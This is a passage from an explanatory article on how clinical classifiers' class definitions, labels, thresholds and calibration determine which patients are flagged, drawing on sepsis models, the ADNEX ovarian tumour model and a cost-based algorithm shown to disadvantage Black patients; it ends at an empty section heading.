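# How class definitions and error tolerance cause harm in clinical classifiers

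## How does a classifier's output become a clinical recommendation?

A clinical classifier is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as blood results or a scan, to put the patient in one of a fixed list of categories. Hospitals use classifiers to screen for disease, support a diagnosis and estimate who is likely to get worse. Each category, such as "high risk" or "melanoma", is called a class, and the full list is called the class set. The program cannot output anything outside the class set. Some classifiers are equations with a few inputs, while others are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable internal weights that can take images directly as input.

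A class affects a patient through the action that follows from it, such as a referral, an operation, or a decision to do nothing. In IDx-DR, software that checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina (diabetic retinopathy), the advice is part of the output. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to be marketed, the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) described two possible results. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the result includes advice to see an eye care professional. Otherwise, it includes advice to return for screening in 12 months. With most classifiers, the advice is in a separate guideline or hospital protocol, and people make several decisions that connect the patient's data to the recommendation. If one of those decisions is poor, patients can come to harm even when the program runs without a fault.

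### From a definition to an action

People define a condition, label cases by that definition, build a classifier that scores patients, set a threshold for the score, and write a rule about what to do with the result. They make choices at every step.

Someone has to decide what counts as the condition. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses ADNEX, a statistical model for women with an ovarian tumour, as its running example. ADNEX uses nine facts, including the woman's age, a blood marker and the size of the tumour, to estimate the risk that the tumour is benign and the risk of each of four malignant classes. One of the four is the borderline tumour, which the developers could have classed as benign. For decisions about surgery, researchers usually merge the four into a single "malignant" class.

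Each past patient then needs a label, which is the class that the data record for that patient. Developers use labels both to train the classifier and to test it. When clinicians want to know something that is hard to measure, developers often use a proxy label, which records something easier to measure. Even a direct label can be unreliable if the outcome is poorly defined. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) give pneumonia as an example in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, because experts disagree about which patients have it and the algorithm therefore has no fixed truth to learn from.

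Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, by a measure of closeness that somebody also has to choose. For a new patient, the model gives a score, which is a probability of malignancy in ADNEX but not a probability in some other models. Challen and colleagues object that the usual accuracy measures ignore what each kind of error does to patients. In a comparison they cite between a skin-lesion classifier and dermatologists, the doctors over-diagnosed malignancy out of caution, which lowered their apparent accuracy. Challen and colleagues consider this habit critical for safety, and they want developers to account for the consequences of both kinds of error when training classifiers.

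Patients who score at or above a threshold go into the positive class. For ADNEX, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. Wynants and colleagues call it a myth that a statistician can determine the best threshold from the data alone, because it depends on how bad each error is. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes guideline thresholds that were instead set at round numbers because round numbers are easy to apply.

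Finally, a rule assigns an action to the class. For example, the March 2026 American cholesterol guideline sorts adults by their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease into four classes, which Consultant360 lists as low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more). According to the American Heart Association, the guideline recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more and describes them as reasonable for the borderline class after a discussion with the patient.

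The cut-offs in that guideline changed along with the score. Consultant360 reports that earlier equations overestimated risk by about 40% to 50%, and epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) equates 3% on the new equations with roughly 7.5% on the old ones. These figures don't quite agree (7.5% divided by 1.5 is 5%), perhaps because the overestimation varied between patients. Either way, using one score's threshold with another score would select different people.

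Developers' error tolerance is the number of errors of each kind that they accept. They can set it through the threshold, the weight they give each kind of error in training, or a required level of performance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) advises manufacturers to set required performance during planning, by choosing measures and acceptance criteria, because these choices can affect what data they collect.

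### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have the condition. A table called a confusion matrix counts these patients by the classifier's output and by whether they have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 (true positives) | 1,940 (false positives) | 2,180 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 7,760 (true negatives) | 7,820 |
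| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags (240 of 300, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (7,760 of 9,700, also 80%). Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (240 of 2,180, or 11%). A clinician looking at a flagged patient needs the PPV, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients known to have the condition, and the clinician does not yet know whether this patient has it.

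The program's overall accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly, is 80%. A program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate but miss all 300 cases, which is why *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns against relying on accuracy when a condition is rare. Accuracy also gives every error equal weight. In *Big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence*, Auger, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) imagine an algorithm that is right 99% of the time and doctors who are right 96% of the time. The doctors are safer if their errors are benign and the algorithm's are fatal.

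Now give the same program to 10,000 patients of whom 3,000 have the condition, as might happen in a specialist clinic. With sensitivity and specificity still at 80%, it finds 2,400 cases, misses 600 and falsely flags 1,400 people. PPV rises to 2,400 of 3,800, or 63%. Nothing about the program has changed. What changed is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, and PPV depends on it directly:

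PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When a condition is rare, there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that even a modest error rate among the healthy produces more false positives than there are true cases. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in real hospitals they can shift too.

They certainly shift with the threshold. Wynants and colleagues applied several thresholds to ADNEX scores in a dataset in which 41% of the women had cancer:

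| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

All four rows come from the same model and the same group of women, so a claim that "the model has a sensitivity of 88%" is incomplete without the threshold. The 31% row has the fewest total errors, but it would be the best choice only if missing a cancer were no worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

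*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) links ADNEX's classifications to the choice of surgery, using data on another 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without, and classified the other 20 women with cancer as low-risk. If surgeons had followed the class alone, those 20 women would have had conservative surgery for a malignant tumour, and the 164 would have had advanced surgery for a benign one.

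### AUROC and calibration

Because the measures in the confusion matrix change with the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the probability that, in a random pair of one patient with the condition and one without, the patient with the condition has the higher score. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 894 women form 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX's AUROC of 0.91 means that it ranked about 91% of them correctly.

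The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimated risks. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. No woman's estimated risk could then exceed 1%, so under the 10% rule nobody would get advanced surgery.

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal that fault. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition. ADNEX underestimated the overall risk among the 894 women. Its predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434.

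Poor calibration changes who gets treated even when a model ranks patients by risk well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that had almost the same AUROC in a study of two million patients (0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham). QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

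Calibration does not guarantee usefulness either. A program that gave each of the 10,000 patients in the worked example a risk of 3% would be perfectly calibrated, since 3% of them have the condition, but it could not distinguish the patients who have the condition from those who don't.

A model can rank patients well and be well calibrated without telling the clinician what to do, because neither measure accounts for how much harm an error does. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that good ranking and calibration do not justify the claim that "our model can be used to aid decisions about ovarian surgery". *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* shows how much the harm depends on the action taken. Its model predicts death in hospital among neurological intensive-care patients, and its calibration was acceptable, with mild overprediction at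 the highest risks. Yet nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. Classing a patient as high risk might do little damage if it led clinicians to watch the patient more closely, but it would be disastrous if it led them to withdraw life support. The paper warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

Evaluations of clinical classifiers do not always include a measure that weighs false positives against true positives according to their consequences, such as net benefit. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the work by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, lists a measure of this kind as essential alongside AUROC and a calibration plot. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, found that studies seldom report one.

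### Three senses of "correct"

People who call a classifier's output correct may mean that the program did what its developers specified, that the output matches the label, or that the recommendation is right for the patient. An output can be correct in one of these senses but not another, as an invented case shows.

The developers at a hospital define bacterial infection as growth of bacteria from a blood sample within two days. They train a classifier on that label, and the hospital adds a rule to stop antibiotics when the output is "no infection". A 70-year-old woman arrives with a fever from a nursing home, where a doctor gave her antibiotics that morning. The program computes a low score, as specified, and outputs "no infection". Two days later her sample has grown nothing because the antibiotics suppressed the bacteria in it, so the output matches the label. But she does have an infection,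 and following the recommendation stopped the treatment for it. The hospital counts her as a true negative in its confusion matrix, which slightly raises the classifier's measured specificity.

The program's outputs for the 60 missed patients in the worked example contradict their labels, so anyone who checks the records can find these errors. But if the developers had asked for a sensitivity of 80%, their specification allowed for that many missed patients in advance, and the program met it.

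Regulators draw a related distinction. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) asks whether the output has a valid association with the clinical condition, whether the software processes its input accurately and reliably, and whether using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population. These questions only roughly match the three senses. The third comes closest to what is right for the patient, but it concerns a population, and the manufacturer states the intended purpose. Software that helps most of the people it classifies could pass even though the woman from the nursing home would still lose her antibiotics.

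## How does the definition of a class decide which patients are flagged?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have no test that confirms it. Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this a basic obstacle to building a sepsis classifier in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders*, because training requires labeled records from thousands of past patients. A doctor can form an opinion about one patient by reading the notes, but developers who need to label a hundred thousand records need a rule that a computer can apply to the data hospitals store, such as laboratory results, drug orders and billing codes. Several such rules exist, and they pick out different patients.

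The definition of a class determines the labels used to train and test a model. The model learns from the training labels which patients to score highly, so a model trained under a different definition may flag different patients. Changing the definition used in testing doesn't change the flags, but it can change which ones count as correct. A hospital that uses the test results to decide whether to switch the model on, or where to set the threshold, is therefore also relying on the definition.

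### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. This score measures failure of the lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system. Hospital records seldom contain a field for "suspected infection", so developers look for patients whose clinicians took a culture (a sample in which bacteria can grow) and gave antibiotics at about the same time.

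Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, uses a measure called SEP-1 to judge how well hospitals treat sepsis. SEP-1 uses older criteria that require organ dysfunction and at least two of four signs of inflammation (abnormal temperature, fast heartbeat, fast breathing, abnormal white cell count). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to count cases nationally. ASE requires stronger evidence of infection, normally a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics.

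Each definition also needs a time zero, the moment at which sepsis counts as having begun. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough, and researchers use time zero to measure how early it came.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model development | Hospital quality reporting | National surveillance |
| Organ criterion | SOFA score up by two or more | Organ dysfunction with two or more signs of inflammation | A marked change, such as doubled creatinine or a new ventilator |
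| Time zero | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Earliest qualifying culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction |

A hypothetical patient with chronic kidney disease arrives at a hospital with a fever. Doctors take cultures and start antibiotics, then stop them after two days because the fever turns out to be viral. His creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has been high for years, but the hospital has no earlier result on file. Chaganti and colleagues assume a starting SOFA score of zero when they have no other information, so his old kidney disease looks like a new rise of two points. He therefore has sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under ASE, because his antibiotics ended too soon and his creatinine never doubled.

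Patients like him seem to be common. Among 96,992 people admitted through an emergency department, 10,175 met Sepsis-3, and only 5,308 of those (52%) also met ASE (Chaganti et al.). Kidney, liver and clotting disorders were more frequent among the patients who met only Sepsis-3, which suggests that Sepsis-3 often picks up chronic illness. But ASE isn't a definitive standard either, because it requires four days of antibiotics. It therefore depends on what doctors decided to prescribe, and may leave out real infections that cleared quickly.

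### One model, measured against all three

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a classifier that many American hospitals already use. The health record software company Epic Systems supplies the model, which gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. The score is not a probability. Hospitals train the model's second version on their own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, trained it on about 250,000 visits with Sepsis-3 as the label. From March to August 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence treatment. Dutta and colleagues labelled the 198,494 visits from that period by each definition in turn.

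| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Of these, sent home from the emergency department | 374 | 44 | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median warning before time zero | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The model performs best on SEP-1 when judged by AUROC, but on Sepsis-3 when judged by AUPRC.

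Dutta and colleagues don't explicitly explain the high AUROC on SEP-1, but their figures suggest two likely reasons. First, SEP-1 patients should be easier to tell apart from everyone else. They qualify through abnormal vital signs and failing organs, and the model takes vital signs and laboratory results as inputs. They were also very ill, with 21.9% dying in hospital, compared with 18.7% of the ASE patients. Second, SEP-1 has the latest time zero, which gives the model more hours of data before the deadline. ASE has the earliest, and the three AUROCs fall in the same order as the three waiting times. Both explanations are inferences, and three definitions are too few to test them.

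All three AUROCs depend partly on which patients are included. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis by any definition, so the model could easily rank them low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE. The order is the same as for all visits, but the values are much lower.

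Precision is higher for Sepsis-3 largely because Sepsis-3 has the most cases, and PPV rises with prevalence. Dividing each AUPRC by the prevalence, which is the AUPRC that random scores would achieve, helps allow for this. The model's AUPRC was about 13 times the chance level for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for ASE. Training on the Sepsis-3 label may also have improved the Sepsis-3 results, but we can't tell by how much because the study had no version of the model trained on the other two definitions.

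Scoring the model against a different sepsis definition doesn't change who gets an alert or how much work the alerts create for nurses. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of visits, or about 42,000. About 4,800 of these were Sepsis-3 cases, so the PPV was 11.4%, with a sensitivity of 82.4% and a false-positive rate of 19.3%. If a hospital scored the same flags against SEP-1, the PPV would be at most about 5.6%, even if the model had flagged all 2,366 SEP-1 cases.

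The definition could still change whether a hospital uses the model. Net benefit was higher for Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 than for ASE, and was positive only when false positives were given little weight. The PPV did not pass 50% under any definition, however high the threshold. Dutta and colleagues warn that alerts based on the score alone might help the few patients who develop sepsis but lead to overtreatment of many who don't.

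### When does sepsis begin?

Developers who agree on Sepsis-3 can still label the same patient differently, because the definition does not fix a time of onset. Published studies have variously placed onset when the organs deteriorate, when doctors first suspect an infection, or at whichever comes earlier. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) tested all three onset definitions on one database of intensive-care patients, using boosted decision trees, a neural network and a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of onset definition and model.

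| Time of onset | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ deterioration | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever came earlier | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The boosted trees score highest and the survival model lowest in every row, so the ranking of methods holds when everyone uses the same definition of onset, but not when people compare across rows. The survival model scored 0.844 with onset at suspected infection, while the boosted trees scored 0.829 with onset at the earlier event. If two papers had each reported one of those numbers, a reader would wrongly conclude that the survival model was better.

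The choice of onset time changed the results mainly by removing some of the easier patients from the test. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so the onset time determined who was excluded. Taking the earlier event removed the most patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three readings, the neural network scored 0.012 higher under "suspected infection" than under "whichever came earlier", down from 0.063. The misleading comparison also disappeared, because the survival model's score fell from 0.844 to 0.795.

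A higher AUROC is not a reason to prefer one definition of sepsis onset over another. Cohen and colleagues think that organ deterioration is the most clinically justified definition, although the models did better with suspected infection. Suspected infection depends on what a doctor does, and a model may be able to predict a doctor's next order without much information about the patient's organs.

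These differences have made the research hard to pool. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies. Twelve used definitions related to Sepsis-2, nine used its successor Sepsis-3, and one relied on intensive care clinicians to identify the cases. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some researchers had dropped patients without sepsis to balance their data. Moor and colleagues concluded that they could not combine the results.

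### Billing codes as labels

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes so that insurers will pay for treatment. These codes are already in the database, so using them as labels takes little work. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news article, that Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested that version at Michigan, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently. He also objected that Epic had set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

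Labels based on billing records leave out the patients who most need a warning. If doctors overlook a case of sepsis, nobody bills for it, and the patient is labelled as not having sepsis in the training data. The model then learns to give similar patients a low score. For the cases that doctors did recognise, it learns to predict when they recognised the sepsis, and by then an alert adds little.

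The Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to those used by Medicare and the CDC and ignoring scores that came after a clinician had acted. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He considers a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

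It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the label. Dutta and colleagues cite a test elsewhere that used billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, close to Epic's own figure, which fits Singh's account. But that test involved other patients, and the Michigan researchers had changed both the definition and the timing. Timing alone can have a large effect. In another study Dutta and colleagues cite, the first version's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment.

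For the second version, Epic replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3. In an emergency-department study cited by Dutta and colleagues, the new version had an AUROC of 0.90 on Sepsis-3, compared with 0.77 for the old one. Epic had also changed the type of model and introduced local training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new label. The new version's AUROC still varies between hospitals, from 0.82 to 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

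Billing labels can also change while the patients stay the same. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* describes evidence that growing awareness and financial incentives have led American clinicians to code sepsis more diligently. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite a study which found that recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, when Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell, as one would expect if hospitals had begun to code milder cases.

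Diagnosis codes can also miss a rise in a disease. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that between 2009 and 2018, sepsis rose by 2.8% a year when measured from clinical records but fell by 2.9% and 4.0% a year by two methods that used diagnosis codes. A developer who trained a classifier on the codes would have used a shrinking sepsis class while sepsis was probably becoming more common.

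In October 2015, American hospitals and insurers switched from the ICD-9 international diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which increased the number of codes from about 14,600 to 71,500. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, studied insurance claims from more than 18 million people across the switch. Researchers and insurers usually group codes into broader categories and use those as classes. In two widely used grouping systems, about 16% of the categories grew or shrank by at least 20% immediately after the switch.

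Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in the grouping system that American health insurance marketplaces use. Ellis and colleagues traced the rise to 2015, when the system began to count a common type, the non-ST-elevation heart attack, in its heart-attack category. That category gained about 1.2 people per 10,000, while a neighbouring category that includes unstable angina lost about 0.9 at the same time, so most of the extra cases had probably been reclassified from one to the other. A second grouping system, which had always counted non-ST-elevation cases as heart attacks, showed no jump.

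A classifier trained on the older heart-attack category would have learned to exclude these patients, and after October 2015 those exclusions would count as missed heart attacks. The category for diabetes with chronic complications grew by 92.4% in the same system for a similar reason. Many of the new codes combine diabetes and a complication, which doctors had previously recorded separately.

*Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found that the change to ICD-10-CM had little effect in seven of eight mental health categories. The exception was a group of psychotic disorders, whose recorded rate fell, probably because the search tool clinicians use to look up diagnoses had linked certain search terms to different codes. Broad classes were also more stable. Ellis and colleagues found no large jumps in the broadest grouping they studied, which has only 19 categories.

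### Cost as a label for need

Sepsis labels are meant to record sepsis, but developers sometimes knowingly use a proxy label, which records something other than what they want to identify. The best-documented case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because no database records need directly, the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

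Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective from a large academic hospital, along with records of the patients' later health and costs. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided for their own patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

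Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm did what its developers had asked. Obermeyer and colleagues used a form of calibration as their test of bias. For an outcome *Y* and a score *R*, the average of *Y* should be the same in both groups at every value of *R*:

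E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The equation roughly holds when *Y* is cost, but fails when *Y* is the number of chronic conditions. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, such as transport and work, and to mistrust and discrimination in the care itself. If one group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate forecast of cost will understate how ill that group is.

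To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
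| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models flag noticeably different people, and the share of Black patients among those flagged nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Yet the models perform similarly on the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of them.

The same study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in Black patients' share of those who would qualify automatically, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. These swaps used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the label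 can do.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less on their own. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

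The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition appears in a record only after someone diagnoses it, and people with less access to care will have fewer diagnoses, so the study may understate the gap. A more serious problem is that neither illness nor cost measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the relabelled models still rely on that assumption.

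The developers had sensible reasons for choosing to predict cost. Insurers record costs precisely and for everyone, cost rises with illness, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A developer who followed that standard would have seen a good result and no sign of a problem.

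### Labels that miss disease, and labels that include too much

A doctor's judgement can be a poor label too. Radiologists rate the severity of knee arthritis on X-rays with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Surgeons are more likely to operate on knees with a high grade. Black patients in the United States report considerably more knee pain than other patients, and the difference hardly shrinks when researchers compare people with the same grade. One possible explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

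A neural network trained on a different label learned to predict the pain that patients themselves reported, using only the X-ray. In 1,295 patients who were not in its training data, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's score for 43%. Some of the pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the grade leaves out. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, and classed the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%.

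That last figure comes from a simulation, and nobody has shown that the newly eligible patients would do well after surgery. The network's score also explains only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the X-ray it uses. Pain is still a reasonable thing to predict, because it is what patients want treated.

Cancer labels can err in the opposite direction. Pathologists diagnose cancer from how cells look under a microscope, but some tumours that look malignant grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Diagnosing one of these tumours is called overdiagnosis, and it can harm the patient but cannot help them. Suppose developers train a classifier on 1,000 biopsies. Pathologists labelled 100 of them as cancer, but 20 of those tumours were harmless. A classifier that reproduced every label would have perfect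 sensitivity and specificity. It would also flag 20 people for treatment they did not need, and the confusion matrix would count them as true positives.

Having several pathologists read each slide would make the labels more consistent, but the labels would still describe how tumours look rather than which ones are harmless. To learn that, researchers would have to watch some tumours without treating them, but surgeons remove most tumours soon after diagnosis. A more sensitive classifier could cause more harm by finding small tumours that doctors used to overlook, some of which were better left alone.

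### Choosing better labels

Developers can try to improve a doubtful label by combining it with another. Chaganti and colleagues trained one sepsis model on Sepsis-3 and another on ASE, and each reached an AUROC of 0.88. A third model, built on a consensus of the two definitions, reached 0.90, with a sensitivity of 83.7% at a specificity of 80%.

The improvement is hard to interpret because Chaganti and colleagues tested the consensus model against the consensus label. This makes it a comparison across definitions, the mistake that Cohen and colleagues warn about. Chaganti and colleagues also excluded more than 11,000 patients under each definition who did not meet the criteria but had a sepsis billing code or a positive culture. Excluding these doubtful cases makes the training data cleaner and the test easier, but a hospital cannot exclude them. Specificity dropped to between 47% and 70%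 in patients with chronic kidney, liver or clotting disease, so the patients Sepsis-3 tends to mislabel were still the hardest to classify.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend defining diseases by clinical findings, independently of billing, so that a new payment rule does not alter the class. Epic moved in that direction by adopting Sepsis-3, but doctors' habits still influence the class because Sepsis-3 depends on who orders a culture.

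Where no label is clearly right, developers can try several and compare who gets flagged under each, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Dutta and colleagues similarly call for reporting test results under more than one definition, side by side. That would also protect hospitals when a definition changes, which may happen soon because revised ASE criteria are under review. The existing version is the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital deaths from sepsis.

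## What happens to patients who fit none of the available classes?

Even when every label in the data is right, a classifier can only output the conditions on its list. That list can fail a patient in three ways. It may have no class for the patient's disease. It may have a class so broad that good average results hide poor results on a dangerous subtype. Or its negative class may mean "none of the diseases on this list" while doctors and patients read it as "healthy".

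### Why an unlisted disease gets a listed name

Suppose developers train a neural network to sort photographs of skin growths into three classes: melanoma, mole and benign keratosis (a harmless, scaly growth). A patient has a Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer that is not on the list. The network calculates a raw score for each class, which can be any number, and turns the raw scores into probabilities. Most multi-class networks do this with a formula called softmax:

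probability of a class = e^(its raw score) / (sum of e^(raw score) over all the classes)

With invented raw scores, the patient's result might look like this:

| Class | Raw score | e^(raw score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| Mole | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| Benign keratosis | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

The division makes the three probabilities sum to one, so the highest can never fall below a third. The 93.6% means that the growth looks much more like a mole than like the other two classes, but it may still not be a mole. Raw scores of −4, −1 and −5 would suggest a weaker match to every class but produce the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If the hospital's rule for moles is to do nothing, the cancer will go untreated.

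Developers can avoid the forced choice by giving each class its own yes-or-no probability, so all of them can be low. A patient with an unlisted disease may then get a negative result for everything on the list, which is misleading in a different way.

In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public competition that tested algorithms on real images, including some from categories absent from the training data. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the training images came from eight classes, while 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to an additional "unknown" category. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) report that the 25 best algorithms classed 47.1% of the images from unlisted categories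 as malignant. They warn that using such algorithms in clinics would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The opposite error, classing an unlisted cancer as benign, could do the patient more harm.

Those algorithms were competition entries, but the same thing happens with a product that clinics already use. Medios AI, which carries the European CE mark, checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. *AI in the Shadows* (Das, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) compared its output with an ophthalmologist's examination for 98 patients at a cancer hospital in New Delhi. Medios AI flagged ten patients for diabetic retinopathy, but only two had it. The other eight had leukaemic retinopathy, a complication of leukaemia that causes similar bleeding and pale spots in the retina.

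Five other patients had optic atrophy, a wasting of the optic nerve that can be caused by a tumour pressing on it. The software detected none of these cases, although the pale nerve was obvious on examination. So the software misnamed unlisted diseases that resembled a listed one and missed the rest.

The study was small and did not measure what happened to the patients afterwards. A false label of diabetic retinopathy might help someone with undiagnosed leukaemia if it sent them to an eye specialist who recognised the real cause. The patients with optic atrophy would not have had that chance if the software had been their only examination.

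### Dangerous subtypes inside a broad class

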